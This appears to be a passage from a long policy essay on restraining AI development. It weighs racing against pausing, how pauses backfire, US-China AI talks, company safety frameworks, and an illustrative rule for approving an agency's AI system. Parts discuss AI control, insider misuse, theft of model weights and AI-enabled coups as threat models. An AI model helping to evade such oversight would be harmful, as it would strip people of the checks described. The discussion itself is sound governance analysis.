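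Joining a race can be a mistake even when the other side is already racing. Suppose both countries finish their systems, humanity survives only if both systems are safe, and the two safety efforts succeed or fail independently. The chance of survival is then 50% times 40%, or 20%. With *v* at 0.5, A's payoff from joining the race falls to 0.15, less than the 0.20 it would get by staying out.

False beliefs may be a bigger obstacle than the payoffs. A government that puts the risk of extinction at 5% whatever anyone does would see no safety benefit in restraint, and would race even if the other country held back. In the same example, it would also value mutual restraint no more than mutual racing, so it would have no reason to negotiate. It would have to be convinced that the danger is real before any treaty was possible. If B's view mirrors A's, each country in Carlsmith's example also thinks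 it is the safer builder, and at least one of them must be wrong.

### Keeping democracies ahead

Amodei proposed in 2024 that democracies should win the AI race and then set the terms. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he describes a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer a share of the benefits to countries that support it. Amodei hoped that non-democracies would eventually join by choice. Aschenbrenner suggested a similar plan that year, in which the United States would offer China a deal once an American victory was certain. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, and China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous AI.

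The case for this plan is that a lead would let a country slow down later, at the most dangerous stage, without needing its rivals' agreement or falling behind them. If somebody has to be ahead at that point, it should be a government that courts can overrule and voters can remove.

A lead also shrinks quickly during a pause. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leader stopped, a rival with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The estimate's uncertainty range is five to 14 months, so the rival with a tenth could need anything from 17 months to almost four years. Progress might slow if much of the world stopped, or speed up if AI did more of the research.

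Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that slowing down could help an authoritarian country gain lasting dominance. He doesn't try to settle how that danger compares with extinction, but he doubts anyone can safely ignore it.

The plan assumes that the leading democracies stay accountable. But the United States would hold most of the coalition's power, and V-Dem's experts recorded a sharp fall in checks on the American executive in 2025. Voters in Japan or Germany couldn't remove an American president who misused the coalition's AI. A president planning a coup would want overwhelming military power that depends on machines instead of soldiers. Carlsmith's own greatest concern about plans for restraint is that some would enforce it through the AI-powered military dominance of one country or coalition, "even a democratic one".

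Suppose a citizen of A values an accountable world order at 1 and an unaccountable one at 0.2, whoever runs it. If A's government is certain to stay accountable, this citizen should want A to hold back only if there is at least an 84% chance that B will too. If A's government has an even chance of becoming unaccountable after it wins, A's victory is worth only 0.6, and the required chance drops to 65%. So when a country's institutions decline, its citizens have less reason to race, but its leaders, who may expect to stay in power, would value victory as much as before.

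The coalition also has to race openly before it can offer terms, which gives its rivals a strong reason to race too. A government that expected to become permanently weaker might try to sabotage the coalition's projects, or start a war while it still could. It would also have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country it could no longer threaten. Only checks inside the coalition would hold the winner to its word, so a rival should find the offer more believable from a country with strong courts and an independent legislature.

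### Governments that need restraint themselves

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a government can restrain companies within its borders. Governments already ban some kinds of research, and a serious attempt to enforce a law usually deters most people. He would expect AI companies to justify the safety of dangerous systems in at least as much detail as operators of nuclear power stations and airlines do now. But his optimism applies to governments that make a sincere effort, and bad institutions are a main reason to want a slower pace.

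Some governments lack the competence to regulate frontier AI. The American testing centre could hardly run a licensing system on $10 million a year. More money would solve much of that problem, but it would do little to make a competent government accountable. China's leaders can order any company in the country to stop work, and no Chinese court or legislature can overrule them.

A power to stop AI development could also be used to punish opponents. A federal judge thought the Pentagon had used one of its designations of Anthropic to punish the company. Suppose a president could decide which company may train its next model. The president could quickly approve a company that accepts every military use and keep finding faults with one that doesn't. The second company could sue, but it would have lost its lead by the time it won.

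A government is less likely to restrain itself than to restrain others, which matters a great deal if nonplus is right that most of the risk of a power grab comes from heads of government. Countries with stronger checks on power can help a little from outside. The Netherlands and Taiwan have leverage over the supply of chips, but both depend on American military support, which limits how hard they can press the US government.

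### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse. Several of them are failures of the institutions in charge:

- **Military exemptions.** A government stops civilian work but exempts national security. AI development moves into secret military projects, which are more interested in weapons, answer to fewer people and may be less competent at alignment. The danger of a coup rises.
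- **Covert work.** Development continues underground, or in countries that care less about safety. If there is a treaty, some members may cheat, and others may accuse them of cheating when they haven't, which could start a conflict.
- **A lasting control apparatus.** Enforcing a pause takes inspectors, monitoring and the power to punish. A later government could use them for other purposes, and society becomes more totalitarian.
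- **Permanent prohibition.** A pause that began as a short break never ends, so nobody ever gets the benefits of superintelligence.
- **Safety theatre.** Badly designed rules create paperwork and slow down useful products but leave the real dangers alone.

Bostrom compares a permanent pause to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Each time the launch date arrives, the danger is immediate and the benefits are distant, so those in charge choose another date. He thinks competition would probably prevent this if several countries could launch.

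Other items on the list could happen even under excellent institutions. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again. It might also cause a recession, or leave people exposed for longer to dangers that stronger AI could have reduced. If research on algorithms continued during a three-year pause and computing needs kept halving every eight months, the same chips could do about 23 times as much by the end of the pause. AI could then improve very suddenly, and people would have no experience with the systems in between.

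Campaigning for a pause can do harm too. If no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who warned of one. A campaign could also turn AI into a bitter partisan issue, drive some supporters to violence, or unite the industry against safety researchers. It might even convince governments that AI is so powerful that they have to get it first.

Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is, so the length of the list proves little. Reducing one danger can also increase another, since stricter enforcement reduces cheating but requires a larger control apparatus. He also mentions that even a failed campaign could have benefits, such as more money for safety research. The list is most useful to someone designing a pause, who could, for instance, refuse a military exemption or write an end date into the law.

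### Three kinds of pause

The danger also depends on who pauses. Bostrom considers a unilateral pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, with the developer using some of its lead to take extra precautions. This requires no new agency, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. If the case for caution is very clear, the competitor might agree to stop as well. But leads are so short that such a pause could hardly last much longer than Anthropic's postponement of its next model.

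A government moratorium can last longer, but it increases the risk of bureaucracy, a shift to military work, and a self-coup, in which a sitting leader seizes unlawful powers. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to end on time if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if a mass movement has made the idea of superintelligence shameful. In principle, a government could instead allow development once a company met certain safety standards, but Bostrom warns that these would be hard to write precisely. Writing precise standards for courts and legislatures would be even harder.

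An international ban could avoid some of a national moratorium's problems if it covered armies as well as companies and inspectors could verify compliance. But it would be the restriction most likely to become permanent, because no country would still be developing AI, and the body enforcing it might become a global tyranny. If enforcement were weak, development would continue only in the least cooperative countries and in secret programmes.

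Bostrom also suggests a more modest step, in which the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period if their projects were equally advanced and close to building dangerous systems. Neither side could stop alone without falling behind. Inspectors could confirm that the biggest data centres were idle. In Carlsmith's stag hunt example, each side holds back only if it is confident that the other is doing the same, and inspections would increase that confidence.

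### A regulator or a single project

Carlsmith distinguishes a body that approves AI development from one that carries it out. The American aviation regulator certifies aircraft but doesn't build any, and the drug regulator doesn't make drugs. Similarly, competing AI companies could each submit a safety case, a structured argument that their next step is safe, to a regulator that has no AI project of its own. The regulator would see commercial secrets but keep them from competitors. It could approve or block each step without ever controlling a powerful system.

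If a single project developed the most advanced AI, as one project built the atomic bomb, the same organisation would decide whether the next system is safe and own it. Anyone who took over that organisation would control both the strongest AI in the world and the only body allowed to object to it.

A separate regulator is much safer, but America's aviation regulator doesn't certify fighter aircraft, because the armed forces approve their own. An AI regulator with the same limits would have no say over the military projects that Bostrom worries about.

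Separating approval from control is much harder between countries. If the United States asked an international body to approve a new system, the body's experts would need to see how the system worked. Some of those experts would be Chinese, or might secretly work for China, so American officials would assume that the details would reach Beijing. Chinese officials would have the same fear about American experts. If each side suspected the other of running a hidden project, it would expect every safety case it submitted to help that project.

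Carlsmith describes several ways out, and all have serious costs:

1. The countries could share their secrets freely. The leading country would then give up whatever advantage it had in algorithms, even though the agreement might collapse later.
2. They could stop all frontier development and make no arrangements for approving more. Nobody would have to reveal anything, but the pause would have no planned end.
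3. One country or coalition could decide for everyone. It wouldn't need to share its secrets, but it would have to be strong enough to make the others obey, and it would be judging its own projects.

Better verification technology, perhaps using AI, might let experts check a safety claim without learning the secrets behind it. Such technology would do more than any other invention to keep an international regulator separate from an international project, but nobody has yet shown that it works for a complete safety case.

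Enforcing a slowdown raises the same problem. Countries could monitor data centres and chip supplies with the kinds of inspections and reports they already use in arms control. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident that nobody was building world-threatening AI for at least a few years. Research on algorithms leaves far fewer traces, so making sure that none was happening would require surveillance that he calls "extremely scary in itself". A pause may therefore be possible without a surveillance state for a few years, but probably not for several decades.

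He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, making their powers expire unless countries renew them, and requiring them to work openly. Constitutions often use these protections against abuse, but they work only if a court or government can enforce them against the overseers.

### Who is in charge when a shutdown ends?

A shutdown that everyone obeyed might prevent extinction but still lead to an obedient superintelligence that served a tyrant. If scientists used the time to solve alignment, someone would then have to build superintelligence and choose its goals. An authoritarian ruler who understood what was at stake would try to take control of that project, and would have the army and police to do it. If DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had a serious disagreement with the Chinese government, the government would win. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests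 that Western companies also come under government pressure. Because governments would have set up the shutdown, they would also decide how it ended.

We can use invented numbers to gauge how strong this argument is. Suppose that without a shutdown, there is a 50% chance that the builders lose control of superintelligence and humanity goes extinct. If they keep control, there is a 20% chance that whoever runs it becomes a tyrant, so the overall chance of tyranny is 10%. If a shutdown reduces the chance of extinction to 10%, the chance of tyranny rises to 18% because humanity is more likely to survive. The total chance of disaster still falls from 60% to 28%. On these numbers, tyranny would have to be more than five times as bad as extinction for the shutdown to do more harm than good.

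The shutdown could make capture more likely, for instance by bringing every project under government control. If tyranny is as bad as extinction, the shutdown does more harm than good if it raises the chance of capture from 20% to more than 56%. If tyranny is twice as bad, the threshold is 33%. Someone who fears permanent tyranny much more than extinction therefore has a reasonable case against a government-run shutdown.

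But the same army and police could seize a company that won a race, so racing doesn't remove the danger. Before a shutdown began, countries could reduce the danger by agreeing on the terms for ending it, while several of them still had enough leverage to insist on protections. They would have to settle who could build the first system, who could inspect it and who could refuse permission.

Carlsmith advises people who want a pause mainly for alignment not to assume that it would help just as much with other dangers, or with reforming institutions. Knowledge about technical safety rarely gets worse over time, but the concentration of power easily could.

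### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

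Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start another dialogue on AI. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without one. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that officials held the first session in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

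After Xi visited Washington that month, the two governments said in almost identical statements that they would "exchange views on risks and benefits", hold another session by November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

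*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that none of this commits either country to a slower pace. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans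 in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Human involvement would give some protection against an accidental war but much less against a coup, because that human could be the person planning it.

Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. Bessent said afterwards that American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

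If the race is a stag hunt, the talks help a little. A government that receives a prompt warning about a rival's accident learns that the rival sometimes tells the truth when it would rather not. Comparing tests could also bring the two sides' estimates of the danger closer together. Without some agreement about the danger, neither side has much reason to hold back. But the talks don't yet let either side check whether the other is racing.

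### Which restraints need the least trust?

Forms of restraint differ greatly in how much they require of institutions.

| Form of restraint | Who has to behave well | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| A leading company spends its own lead | The company's leaders and board | The pause ends early, or insiders misuse the unreleased system |
| Two countries warn each other about incidents | The officials who run the channel | Warnings arrive late or not at all |
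| Two countries suspend large training runs for a fixed period | Both governments and the inspectors | One side gains a few months |
| A national regulator licenses new systems | The regulator, the courts and the head of government | Favoured companies get licences, and the government exempts itself |
| Nearly all countries ban frontier development | Most governments and the body that enforces the ban | Secret projects continue, or nobody can end the ban |
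| One project develops AI for everyone | Whoever controls the project | A few people control the strongest AI |

Slowing down requires the least from public institutions when a leading company does it voluntarily, because no government gains new powers and competition limits how long the company can wait. The company still needs a board that would notice if executives used an unreleased system for their own benefit, and this matters more the longer the pause lasts. A company could also leave the race and publish safety research. That requires hardly any trust, but the company gives up all influence over how the remaining companies build their systems.

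Restraints that need little trust usually delay development by only weeks or months. That may be long enough to fix a flaw that a test has just revealed, but it isn't long enough to rebuild a regulator or restore a court's independence. Governments would have to impose any pause long enough for institutional reform, and the worse those governments are, the more dangerous it is to give them that power.

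A fixed term reduces that danger. If a pause lapses after six months unless both countries renew it, neither government can prolong it alone, and a badly run pause can end without anyone having to defeat the people running it. But either government can also let a good pause lapse for bad reasons. If the countries trust each other more after the first six months, they could agree on a longer second term.

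## Who would judge whether institutions are good enough, and by what test?

If the United States and China renewed a pause every six months, they would have to decide each time whether enough had improved to end it. Most existing proposals would settle this with a technical test, and few address who will control the AI afterwards.

### What existing proposals wait for

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

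Of the conditions in plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), scientific consensus is technical, while public support is closer to an institutional condition because people have to be able to refuse. The statement doesn't specify who would ask them or how large a majority would be enough. One commenter on it cited a poll in which 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Those figures might change quickly if AI cured a common cancer. A popular ruler whom no court can restrain might also win public support easily, so requiring it would do little to prevent an AI-enabled coup.

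AI companies' own frameworks depend on capability tests and safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a few dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and must strengthen its safeguards once a model reaches a set level. In September 2026, it placed a model, Astra, at the highest level for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

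OpenAI has also loosened this framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk and said its terms of service would cover them instead. Of the risks OpenAI had tracked, this was the most closely connected to elections and public debate. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. OpenAI's 2025 version also lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as the overall risk doesn't rise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

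Two weeks before OpenAI confirmed Astra's level, it said it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It had a good reason, since most of the text dated from 2023. But a threshold does little to restrain a company that can change it as its models get close. The Financial Times had reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assesses these risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

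Anthropic changed its promises more. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it undertook not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company commits itself to delay in only two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

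- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then wait until it could show that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic would then wait until its own protections were at least as good.

Neither commitment applies if Anthropic has no clear lead and even one competitor is careless, though the company says it would still strongly consider a pause. It says it made the change because the least careful developers would set the pace if careful ones stopped alone. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new policy's lead developer took "significant responsibility" for the change and pointed out that Anthropic could always have revised the old promise.

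Some of the smaller changes concern who can check the company. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders. Since July 2026, it has had to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of everyone with ordinary clearance. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. The company also has to disclose when it redacts a public report.

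Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, any developer should be able to show that even malicious insiders could not use it to cause a catastrophe. This recommendation for the whole industry is the closest either company's framework comes to an institutional condition. Meeting it would probably require controls on everyone up to the chief executive, which would help against the hidden loyalties that Forethought fears. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry recommendations unilaterally, and it has no similar test for whether a government customer answers to courts.

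Laws add some force to these promises. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit new rules in California and the EU. California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but each company writes its own and can change it if it publishes the reasons.

Treaty proposals depend on verification. Carlsmith cites one by Scher and colleagues, under which the United States and China would both join voluntarily and halt further progress. Countries could also agree to build data centres in ways that leave them open to attack, so that each could stop the other if the agreement collapsed. A dictatorship that switched off its computers would pass verification as easily as a democracy that did the same.

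Amodei wants a law that requires testing and lets the government block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The law would need a competent regulator, but its tests would cover the model, not the government that may use it.

| Proposal | What the pace depends on | Who decides | Condition on institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody named | Public consent, left undefined |
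| Anthropic's policy | Abilities, safeguards and competitors' behaviour | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy, plus the board and trust if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks | Controls on insiders, as a recommendation |
| OpenAI's framework | Abilities, safeguards and sometimes competitors' behaviour | OpenAI's leaders, with oversight from its board | None on the governments that use its models |
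| A treaty to halt progress | Verified compliance | Member governments and inspectors | Inspectors' access |
| Amodei's testing law | Test results | A government body | Enough competence to run the tests |

### Could an index do the job?

A rule based on institutional quality needs a measure that is up to date, hard to manipulate and connected to the harm in question. V-Dem's democracy scores are hard to manipulate, but they come out too late and provide little information about any one agency. They are also too imprecise for a cut-off. If a country needed 0.60 to pass, the United States would fail with its score of 0.57, but the uncertainty range around that score runs up to about 0.62, so the government could reasonably argue that it had passed.

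The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators combine existing surveys and expert ratings into six scores, including the rule of law and control of corruption. They cover competence better than V-Dem does. But they are also updated only once a year, and a country could score well even if nobody supervised its intelligence service.

A ranking can become less reliable when governments care about it, as happened with another World Bank product, the Doing Business table, which compared the rules that companies face. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered officials to get Russia into the top 20. Russia rose from 120th to 28th in eight editions, while its courts remained unable to restrain him. The Bank abandoned the table in 2021 after investigators found that staff had altered data, including China's. The governance indicators would be harder to manipulate because they draw on many sources, but no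 government's access to powerful AI has yet depended on them.

The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index is the only one of these measures designed for AI, but it is the least suited to judging whether institutions are good enough. It rates countries' digital infrastructure, skills, regulation and capacity for innovation to show how well their economies could adopt AI. Singapore came top in the first edition, though V-Dem ranks it far lower for liberal democracy. Good networks and plenty of engineers also make mass surveillance easier, so a higher score could sometimes mean more danger.

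Direct checks on a particular organisation are more useful, because an auditor with enough access can find out what it is doing now. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of Anthropic's report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions affected the findings. The review was a real check but a slow one, published 16 weeks after the date it covered.

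Protection for whistleblowers can work faster, because employees often know about misuse first. But it is easy to fake. A hotline may receive no complaints because nothing is wrong or because everyone is afraid to use it. Anthropic's policy allows anonymous reports, gives staff a choice of recipients and promises protection from retaliation. To judge whether such a promise works, an inspector would need to know what happened to the people who relied on it.

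Legal limits on government use relate most directly to abuse of power. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha lists some that Amodei has suggested, including limits on domestic use of autonomous weapons, restrictions on data brokers and a right for citizens to use AI when dealing with the state. Anyone can check whether such a law has passed. But the law may exempt the most dangerous users. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

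### A rule for one agency

Suppose a democracy's national security agency wants an AI system that can search all its intelligence and act on what it finds. The following rule is an illustration, built from the direct checks. The agency may switch the system on only if:

1. Outside inspectors can examine the system, its instructions and its records without notice, and have done so in the past six months.
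2. A published law lists the permitted uses, forbids targeting people for lawful political activity, and lets a court order the agency to stop. Any court ruling on what the law means must also be public.
3. Staff can report misuse directly to the inspectors and to legislators from more than one party, and the agency's head can't dismiss the inspectors.

A panel of five people with security clearance judges whether the agency meets these conditions. Legislators from the governing party choose two members, the opposition chooses two, and the highest court appoints a retired judge. Approval takes four votes, so neither party can grant it alone. The panel must decide within 60 days and, if it refuses, say exactly what is missing. The agency or the inspectors can appeal to a court, and the system stays off until the court rules.

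Approval expires after a year. It ends immediately if anyone dismisses the inspectors, weakens the law or replaces the model with a much more capable one, because a system that offers more power needs stronger checks.

Documents can't show whether the checks work, so the panel has cooperating officials submit 29 illegal requests, such as one to track an opposition politician. If the agency's staff and software stop all 29, the panel can be 95% confident that they stop more than nine in ten such requests.

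A well-checked agency would probably pass after some repairs. Say it stops every planted request, but the inspectors find that one office has not been keeping records. The agency needs six weeks to fix this, and the panel then approves the system. Including the panel's 60 days, the rule has delayed the agency by about three and a half months. That delay would be serious if a foreign attack came in the meantime, so the agency would ask for an emergency exemption. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that a citizens' assembly could set limits for emergencies in advance and judge afterwards whether officials had acted legitimately.

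If a backsliding agency passes the same test in January and the president dismisses the inspectors in June, its approval ends immediately, nine months before V-Dem would publish its scores for the year. But a president willing to dismiss the inspectors may also ignore the panel. The rule would then depend on courts, legislators who control the agency's budget, and the company that supplies the model. The law could require the company to cut off an agency without approval, but the company couldn't do so if the agency had its own copy, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how a government can punish a supplier for refusing. The rule therefore works best early on, while judges can still enforce it.

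An agency can have a good law, inspectors and a hotline but pass only on paper, because the inspectors visit by appointment and one tired official approves everything the system recommends. If its checks stopped even four in five illegal requests, it would have only about a 0.15% chance of stopping all 29 requests planted in the test. The test's main weakness is that staff may learn to recognise planted requests. They may also refuse a junior analyst but obey the director, so some of the requests would have to appear to come from the director.

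Planted requests also can't expose a programme that everyone inside believes is legal. The US National Security Agency collected records of millions of Americans' phone calls for years with a secret court's approval. The public learned of it from a contractor's leak in 2013, and in 2015 an appeals court held that the law had never authorised the collection. The second condition therefore requires courts to publish their interpretations of the law.

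### Could companies or governments capture the judge?

Karpf expects AI companies to capture the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside them. Amodei compares them to banking supervisors, but those supervisors have power because the law puts them inside banks. Karpf thinks the evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its fraud came out. He predicts that an evaluator who works beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

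METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence against this, but the disagreement was mild and did the company little harm. A better answer is for the government to pay evaluators from a compulsory charge on AI companies. Fifty evaluators earning $400,000 each, about what Karpf has seen Anthropic offer for entry-level jobs, would cost $20 million a year. That is twice the budget of the American testing centre, but very little for the industry. The law could also stop evaluators from joining a company they had recently judged, though this would make them harder to recruit.

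Capture by the government is the greater danger for the panel, so the two parties share the appointments. No such arrangement exists between countries. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that evaluators hired by AI companies and using the companies' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government. They propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of both companies and governments, as a witness that all sides could believe.

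An assembly of ordinary people would be harder for the industry to corrupt than a permanent agency, because its members have no careers in the industry to protect. It would also be slow. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* favours a worldwide process of this kind if there were a few years for it, but warns that there may not be. An assembly is therefore better suited to writing the conditions than to deciding whether a particular agency has met them.

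### What if nobody ever passes?

A determined minority of scientists could prevent "broad scientific consensus" for decades if they kept objecting. Carlsmith warns against demanding formal proof or near-total agreement, because waiting is also dangerous. He adds that changing the standards may make sense if projects outside the rules are catching up.

A rule can avoid part of this problem by using conditions that some real agency already meets and by requiring the judge to decide by a deadline and list what is missing. Relaxing the standard whenever a rival gets close is riskier, because the most careless developer would then set the standard for everyone else. Anthropic's new policy already has this weakness. A compromise would be to reconsider the conditions only when an approval expires, and to do so in public.

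### Would it shut out poor countries?

A rule based on national indices would exclude many countries partly because they are poor, since reliable networks and well-staffed ministries cost money. It would also look self-serving if the countries that build AI wrote the standard, approved themselves and rejected everyone else. Indian officials made a similar complaint when they used the term "nuclear apartheid" for the treaty that let five states keep nuclear weapons while barring others from having them.

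The best reply is to judge uses instead of countries. A clinic in Kenya would need no approval for a diagnostic tool, while an American intelligence agency would have to pass the full test. Countries with few inspectors could share a regional team, funded by the same charge on AI companies, and these countries should have a vote when governments write the conditions. An honest agency in a poor country could then pass before a badly supervised one in a rich country.

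This reply doesn't work for conditions on AI development. If developers everywhere had to wait until Washington and Beijing had better institutions, patients in Kenya would wait longer for new medicines because of two governments they can't vote out.

### What if someone copies the model?

No panel can stop a foreign police force from running a model whose weights are on the internet. The rule would still bind agencies at home, because a court can forbid officials to use software even if it is free. But the objection is correct about the unaccountable governments that cause the most concern, and the last good chance to keep a model from them comes before anyone publishes or steals its weights.

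Everyone else's security depends on the developer's. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers be able to show that theft of a model's weights would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a leading state backed the thieves. Meeting that standard takes competent engineers, managers who will accept slower work, and outsiders who can check that it has been met.

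### Deployment or development?

Requiring institutions to be good enough makes much more sense for deployment than for development. When a specific agency wants to use a system, a reviewer can inspect its budget and records. If the reviewer wrongly refuses, the agency can keep using its older system and apply again. Development affects nearly every institution in the world, and nobody could say which ones would have to improve first or who should have the authority to decide that they had.

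The exception is the developer, which is the first to use each new model. It is reasonable to require that, before training a much stronger model, the developer can prevent theft, its controls bind its own leaders, and outside inspectors have access they can't lose by giving a bad report. These conditions apply to one organisation, so a regulator could test them much as the panel tests the agency.

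If an unaccountable police force could steal the stronger system, the developer should wait until it can protect the system. That might take a year or two, whereas waiting for the police force to become accountable could take generations.
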